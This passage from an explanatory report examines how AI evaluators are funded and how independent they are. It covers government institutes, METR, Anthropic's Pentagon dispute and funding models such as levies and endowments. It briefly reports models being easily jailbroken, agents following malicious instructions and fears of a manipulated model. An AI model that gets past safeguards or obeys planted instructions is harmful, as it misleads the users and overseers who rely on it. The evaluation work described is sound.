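| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Executive decision |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Change in 2025 | Dropped bias and free speech | Gained a duty to support American industry |

### Can they criticize a company the government courts?

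Both institutes publish some unwelcome findings. In May 2024 the British institute reported that five leading models were all highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get around their safeguards. But it gave the models colour names, so readers couldn't tell which company had made each one. Later that year the two institutes published joint tests of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In September 2025 CAISI published a harsh report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. The finding may well be right, but it also suited Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who welcomed it as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The report is therefore weak evidence that CAISI could be as harsh about an American company.

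The British government has sought partnerships with some of the companies its institute tests. It announced one with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute, and signed another with OpenAI five months later. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the October package as a way to help British AI firms grow as well as to protect the public. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

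The October package also includes £100 million for a new national laboratory to defend against biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will together contribute up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the laboratory's initial resources. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but a minister who relies on the companies to support the laboratory may be reluctant to annoy them through the institute.

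The institute's staff are civil servants, who may not disclose official information without permission. They can criticize a model in a report if their department lets them publish it, but they can't campaign against a government policy they think is unsafe. By contrast, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the British government's economic forecasts, has a legal duty to publish its own conclusions, whether or not ministers like them.

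Closeness to ministers does help findings reach people who can act on them. In September 2026 the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The AI Security Institute's (2026) letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, is dated November 29, and his office published it the next day. Few charities could get a letter to him so quickly. But an adviser who helped shape a policy is badly placed to tell the public that it has failed.

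### What evaluators give governments in return

The AI Security Institute is both a partner of METR and one of its funders. If the two reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement counts for slightly less than two independent opinions. METR's list of funders doesn't give the terms of the institute's support.

Standard British government grants forbid recipients from using the money to lobby Parliament or ministers. The government adopted this rule in December 2016, after charities successfully opposed a broader one. If METR's grant follows the standard terms, METR can't use that money to argue for AI regulation but can use other donors' money to do so. The Mexico City Policy also restricts how foreign NGOs use money from other donors.

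METR has a contract to give the European AI Office technical help in assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. The Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of the most capable models and can fine them. METR therefore helps design tests that a regulator may use against companies that METR relies on for access. A company might become more cautious about what it shows METR, even if METR never passes on anything confidential. Losing this small contract would probably harm METR less than losing the companies' trust.

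Governments can also attach terms to work they don't pay for. METR belongs to a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that advises NIST on AI. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. A member could continue its own safety research but would find it harder to raise the subject within the consortium.

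An evaluator that works for one government may also look suspect to another. Colin Powell's description of aid agencies as a "force multiplier" created this problem for American NGOs in Afghanistan. American officials could similarly see an evaluator with British and European contracts as a way to bring in foreign regulation.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

A government customer can pressure an AI company by threatening to stop buying. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

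According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. It thought the model wasn't reliable enough for the first, and it argued that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI made such surveillance so much more powerful. Anthropic was still willing to help the military, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

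The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Its position was much like that of a donor who restricts a grant but never receives a report on how the charity spent it.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to protect military systems from sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it.

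Dario Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

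Anthropic could easily afford to lose the original contract, which was worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.3 percent of its revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. But it feared that the wider measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many of its customers also work for the government. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

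A smaller threat of this kind would deter many suppliers from refusing a government's demands. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a government contract and thinks refusing a demand carries a 10 percent risk of losing $3 billion in other business. The expected loss from refusing is $300 million, three times what the company earns from the contract in a year.

Hegseth's order could also have affected evaluation. Accenture does a lot of work for the US military, and under the order as he announced it, Accenture would have had to give up that work to become Anthropic's paid evaluator in September.

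### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make defence contractors boycott Anthropic.

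The government's own conduct was some of the strongest evidence that it did not seriously believe Anthropic might sabotage its systems. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official negotiating with Amodei sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

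A federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the measure and described the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

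The courts disagreed mainly about trust. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the military has it, and that the military tests each new model before use. But Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the Washington majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A company could do that before delivery, and testing might miss it. This is a fair concern about any AI supplier, though, and Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude's technology is no riskier than that of other models.

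The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights within the law. Thayer (2026) makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't justify barring an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

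By September 11 the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

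For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling bars it from making contractors stop using Claude in their other work.

### Was this like an aid group refusing a condition?

Like MSI when it refused the Mexico City Policy, Anthropic gave up government money rather than accept terms it thought would harm people. Lin's ruling and the Supreme Court's 2013 decision on the anti-prostitution pledge both let the government choose whom to pay but limited its power to use money to control what an organization says.

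But in the aid cases the government attached a condition to its money, whereas Anthropic put a condition on the government's use of Claude, much as a donor restricts how a charity uses a grant. The government's objection is easier to understand here, because a condition like Anthropic's limits what the army can do and a clinic's refusal to sign a pledge doesn't.

Anthropic's punishment also went further than MSI's. MSI lost its American funding, but no president told every company that supplied the US military to stop dealing with it. But Anthropic was far better able to withstand the punishment. Its valuation roughly quadrupled between February and November, while MSI had to cut services to patients.

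Neither kind of refusal did much to change the government's behaviour. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, just as other agencies could take the European money MSF refused. Anthropic kept its model out of two uses it thought dangerous, but it could not stop the Pentagon from looking for another model to do the same work.

### Political distrust of evaluators

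Hegseth's February statement also accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". By September some critics were also suspicious of outside evaluators. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading companies.

The critics could point to real connections. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR began as part of a research group that Christiano founded. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

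Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) turned these suspicions into a broader political argument. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, says that safety groups publicize alarming incidents, donors pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more evaluators. It also says that investors in AI companies fund the groups that assess those companies. It objects that "the people defining the danger are proposed as its official referees", and it fears that experts who once wanted to police social media will now decide what AI models may say.

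Part of this criticism is sound. Some donors have stakes on both sides, and an evaluator that warns of a danger may gain work and influence if a government believes the warning. A law requiring embedded evaluators would give considerable power to a small, unelected group of like-minded people.

The foundation's case against METR itself is weaker. It complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR measures AI models correctly. It also objects that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government. But these critics can't reasonably expect evaluators to have the access and money they need while avoiding both the companies and the government.

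METR answers that it takes no money from AI companies and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board only after the investigation ended. This is a good defense of the published findings, though the investigator would need to stay out of future work on OpenAI. Evaluators and companies also argue that the field has always been small and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to testing them.

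The White House would rather have the industry find ways to police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," one official told Curi about the companies. If the problem with METR is that it is too close to AI companies, giving its job to the companies makes that problem worse. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, among the businesses that already evaluate AI systems. It has fewer ties to effective altruism than METR, but it gets nearly all its revenue from the US government. If it had to assess a model that the Pentagon wanted to use, or one from a company the Pentagon had just blacklisted, its largest customer would have a stake in the result.

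## Which funding arrangements could replace the money that is refused?

An evaluator that refuses money from companies and governments could ask many people for small gifts or apply to a pooled fund, which combines money from several contributors. It could also use fees that AI companies must pay by law, or the returns from an endowment. These arrangements differ in who pays, who chooses the recipient, who can stop the payments and how long the arrangement takes to set up.

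### Mass giving

MSF gets 98 percent of its income from private sources, but took decades to get there. It began organized fundraising only in the early 1980s, about ten years after its founding, according to MSF-CRASH's *The Challenges of Globalization of International Relief and Development*. It set itself a minimum of 60 percent private money, so public bodies could still supply up to 40 percent.

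MSF's American office opened in the late 1980s and relied heavily on direct mail because it took no US government money, according to NonProfit PRO's *Healing Ways*. In 2025 the office raised €729 million, 28 percent of MSF's private income. MSF would therefore face a serious shortfall if the American public turned against it.

Disasters can bring in donors quickly. After the 2004 tsunami, the American office gained more than 130,000 donors in two weeks. That was more than it had expected to recruit by mail in a year, according to NonProfit PRO's *Case Study*. It then had to persuade people who had given once to keep giving.

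Growth is much slower in ordinary years. Doctors Without Borders Canada's *2020 Financial Independence And Accountability* counted more than 7 million donors worldwide in 2020, and MSF had 7.45 million in 2025. Income from individuals still rose by €218 million in 2025, but half of the increase was money people left to MSF in their wills. A young organization gets little of this money, because people tend to leave it to charities they have supported for years.

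Raising money is also getting more expensive. MSF's fundraising costs grew by 48 percent between 2021 and 2025, while its private income grew by 36 percent. Each additional euro cost about 19 cents to raise, compared with an average of 14 cents in 2021.

METR accepts donations through its website, but its fundraising appeal suits people who already follow AI research. While MSF can show donors a child it has treated, METR advertises achievements such as its finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months for six years.

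Evaluators also have to compete with AI companies for staff, so a small gift covers little of the cost of an employee. In 2025 MSF spent about €14,400 on each full-time, locally hired member of its programme staff, equivalent to about 63 average gifts of €227. An evaluator that had to spend $500,000 a year on each employee would need about 1,950 gifts of that size to pay for one.

A team of 35, about the size of METR, would then cost $17.5 million a year. If its fundraising costs were like MSF's, it would need roughly 80,000 donors, only about 1 percent as many as MSF has. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which 86 percent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. However, supporting standards in a poll doesn't mean that someone would donate.

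Somebody would also have to pay to recruit donors before their gifts arrived. Suppose it costs $200 to recruit a donor who gives $100 a year, half of the new donors stop after the first year, and a fifth of the rest stop each year after that. The average recruit gives $190 in three years and $222 in four, so the evaluator recovers the $200 only in the fourth year. Recruiting 80,000 donors would cost $16 million. A foundation could fund recruitment instead of research, and the evaluator would then need the foundation less each year.

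If an AI evaluator relied on public appeals, no single donor could stop its work, but donors as a group could still influence it. Frightening findings probably raise more money than reassuring ones, so the evaluator would have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI.

### Pooled funds

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which took its present form in 2006, collects money before disasters happen, mostly from governments. Contributors can't earmark the money, and the UN's emergency relief coordinator decides which crises receive it. It normally goes to UN agencies, so NGOs get a share only if an agency passes some on.

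The UN also runs pooled funds for individual countries in crisis. Donors choose which country to support, but they can't direct their money to particular projects there. The UN's senior humanitarian official in the country chooses the projects, with advice from donors, UN agencies and NGOs. These funds can pay NGOs directly.

In the Start Fund, NGOs make the decisions themselves. A network of aid agencies launched it in 2014 for smaller crises that attract little attention. When a member raises an alert, other members decide within 72 hours whether to release money and which projects to support. They know which agencies can do the work, but they may approve one another's projects hoping to get the same treatment later. This would be a greater risk in the small, close-knit field of AI evaluation.

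Pooled funds still rely on governments to give up control voluntarily, and most governments have been reluctant. Ministers like to tell voters exactly what their taxes bought, which is difficult when the money goes into a pool. In the Grand Bargain of 2016, large donors and aid agencies agreed that 30 percent of humanitarian money should be unearmarked or only loosely earmarked by 2020. Several donors met the target, but the group as a whole did not.

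AI safety also has pooled funds, though they are much smaller. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The money came from the four companies and several philanthropists. The outside nonprofit that first ran the fund closed in 2025 and the Forum took over, so the companies' own association now manages money for research into the risks of their products.

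The Alignment Project, announced in July 2025, has a more independent manager, the UK's AI Security Institute. It began with £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian governments, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences. Both funds support research projects, but an evaluator also needs steady income to keep a team ready for when a company finishes a model.

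Pooling makes it harder for a company to punish an evaluator. Suppose four companies each pay a different evaluator $10 million a year. A company that dislikes a report can cut off its evaluator's entire income. If the companies instead pay into a pool that the evaluators share equally, a company that leaves reduces each evaluator's income by only a quarter. An evaluator could probably survive that, but the other three evaluators would have a reason to discourage it from publishing harsh reports.

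Kalkar and colleagues describe funding arrangements from other industries. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of these sponsors and of each other. The International Accord, which improves safety in garment factories, charges clothing brands on a sliding scale, but membership is voluntary, so a brand with dangerous suppliers can stay out.

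Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled fund, but a voluntary one would have the same weakness, because the AI company with the most to hide would have the least reason to join.

### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a factory can no longer choose or pay its own auditor. In 1995 farmers there took the state government to court for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The court ordered highly polluting plants to undergo outside audits (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, 2019).

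The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the rules looked strict in other ways. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could inspect the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. A report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

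Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
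- Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, and that 73 percent were at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal.

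The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't have come only from selecting more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39 percent of the plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' readings.

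Plants under the new system also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports a 28 percent reduction in air and water pollutants. But most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction of 0.21 standard deviations also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

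The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, probably because an honest report put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power more than 70 percent of the time when state inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Similarly, an honest report on an AI model may change little unless somebody is willing to penalize the company.

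The researchers tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings if nobody rechecked their work, and even with rechecks, plants could still look for lenient auditors if auditors weren't assigned to them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

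Gujarat adopted only some of these changes. The regulator approved them in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But according to 3ie, nobody was rechecking the readings on site as of 2019. Gujarat is therefore using a version that the experiment didn't test. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but didn't introduce them.

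India's national audit rules of 2025 also call for auditors to be assigned at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The rules forbid auditors to have financial ties to the plants they inspect. But they leave auditors' fees to any guidelines the government may issue, as Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes.

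### A levy on AI companies

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. Companies would have to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they found.

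Gujarat assigned auditors at random, whereas a committee would assign AI evaluators after comparing their plans, skills and prices. A committee can find the right specialist for a model, but evaluators would have to stay on good terms with the committee's members. The fund would set aside money for repeat tests but release it only for a documented reason. An evaluator whose reports never aroused suspicion could expect no recheck, so the administrator should also recheck some reports at random.

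Kalkar and colleagues draw on two American precedents for compulsory fees. Public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have helped pay for the government's review of new medicines. Both show that a government can make an industry pay for its own oversight, but they are weak precedents for assigning evaluators, because American companies still hire their own auditors and the drug fees pay for a regulator's staff. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent, because it can appoint an outside reviewer for a financial firm and make the firm pay.

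An invented example shows how a levy might work. Suppose the law charges five AI companies 0.1 percent of their revenue.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $60 million |
| B | $50 billion | $50 million |
| C | $30 billion | $30 million |
| D | $8 billion | $8 million |
| E | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Total | $150 billion | $150 million |

The administrator spends $80 million on ten assessments, two for each company. It keeps $38 million for repeat tests and emergencies. Another $15 million goes to developing methods and training new evaluators, $5 million to public reporting and $12 million to running the fund.

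The Herfindahl index for this fund is 0.31, so its income is about as concentrated as if it had three equal funders. But the companies can't legally withhold payment over a report they dislike. If A refused to pay, the others would still supply $90 million, enough to fund all ten assessments while the administrator took A to court.

A would probably complain that it paid $60 million for the same two assessments that E got for $2 million. But if all five companies paid equally, each would owe $30 million, or 1.5 percent of E's revenue and 0.05 percent of A's. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale that also accounts for how much work each company's models require.

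Assigning evaluators would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, because AI has fewer evaluators to choose from. Changing evaluators often would also lose what each one had learned about a company's systems. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields.

Accuracy is also harder to reward, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney again. The administrator could still have a second team rerun specific tests and compare the results. Donors could start paying for this without waiting for a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on auditors' work.

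A compulsory levy would need legislation, and the same legislation could require companies to give evaluators access to their models, which no donor can do. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state approve AI evaluators, but it doesn't require any company to use one. A bill in Congress would require large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months.

Politicians could also weaken a levy after passing it. Congress has to renew the American drug fees every five years, and the industry takes part in the negotiations. A government that wanted to please AI companies could lower the rate or appoint a friendly administrator.

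### Endowments

An endowment is money that an organization invests so it can pay for its work from the returns. The organization needs capital equal to its yearly budget divided by the share of the endowment it can safely spend each year.

| Yearly budget | Spending 3 percent a year | Spending 4 percent | Spending 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $333 million | $250 million | $200 million |
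| $30 million | $1 billion | $750 million | $600 million |
| $150 million | $5 billion | $3.75 billion | $3 billion |

Living off an endowment would be unworkable for a large aid organization. MSF would need more than €62 billion to cover its 2025 spending by withdrawing 4 percent a year. It holds only €18 million that donors require it to keep for the long term, which is less than three days' spending. But evaluators are small, and some of their potential donors are extremely rich. An endowment of $750 million would be less than 1 percent of what Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away.

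Founders might well give shares instead of cash. Suppose an evaluator with an annual budget of $30 million holds its whole $750 million endowment in shares of one AI company. If its report on that company's new model cuts the share price by 10 percent, the evaluator loses $75 million, or two and a half years' budget.

Selling the shares would remove most of this conflict, but the evaluator would have to sell before it started work, because insider trading laws could prevent a sale once it had seen a listed company's secrets. An outside manager with no access to the evaluator's findings could handle the sale. The manager would also have to exclude AI companies from the portfolio, because a fund that tracks the whole American stock market holds a lot of Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

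A donor could also fund an organization for a fixed period, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about what people may post. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract, so Meta can't easily remove a critic. But the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. To support the same annual spending permanently at 4 percent a year, Meta would have needed to put in about $540 million.

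An AI evaluator may be better off with ten years of secure funding than with a smaller permanent budget. If investments earn 3 percent a year after inflation, about $256 million would pay for a $30 million annual budget for ten years, compared with $1 billion for a permanent endowment. The evaluator would have to look for new money near the end of the ten years, and might then become more cautious about offending potential donors.

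If an evaluator has a permanent endowment, nobody can cut off its funding when it becomes lazy or incompetent. The donor could let independent trustees move the money to another evaluator after a bad outside review, as long as neither the donor nor any AI company could choose the trustees.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the recipient | Who can stop payment | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
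| Mass giving | The public | Each donor | Only many donors at once | Decades for MSF, perhaps five to ten years for a small evaluator |
| Voluntary pooled fund | Governments, companies and foundations | A manager, a committee or other recipients | Any large contributor can withdraw its share | Months to a few years |
| Compulsory levy | AI companies | An independent administrator | Legislators | Several years, including the time to pass a law |
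| Endowment | One or a few rich donors | The donor at first, then possibly trustees | Trustees, if the donor gives them that power | Months once a donor agrees, longer if it has to sell shares |
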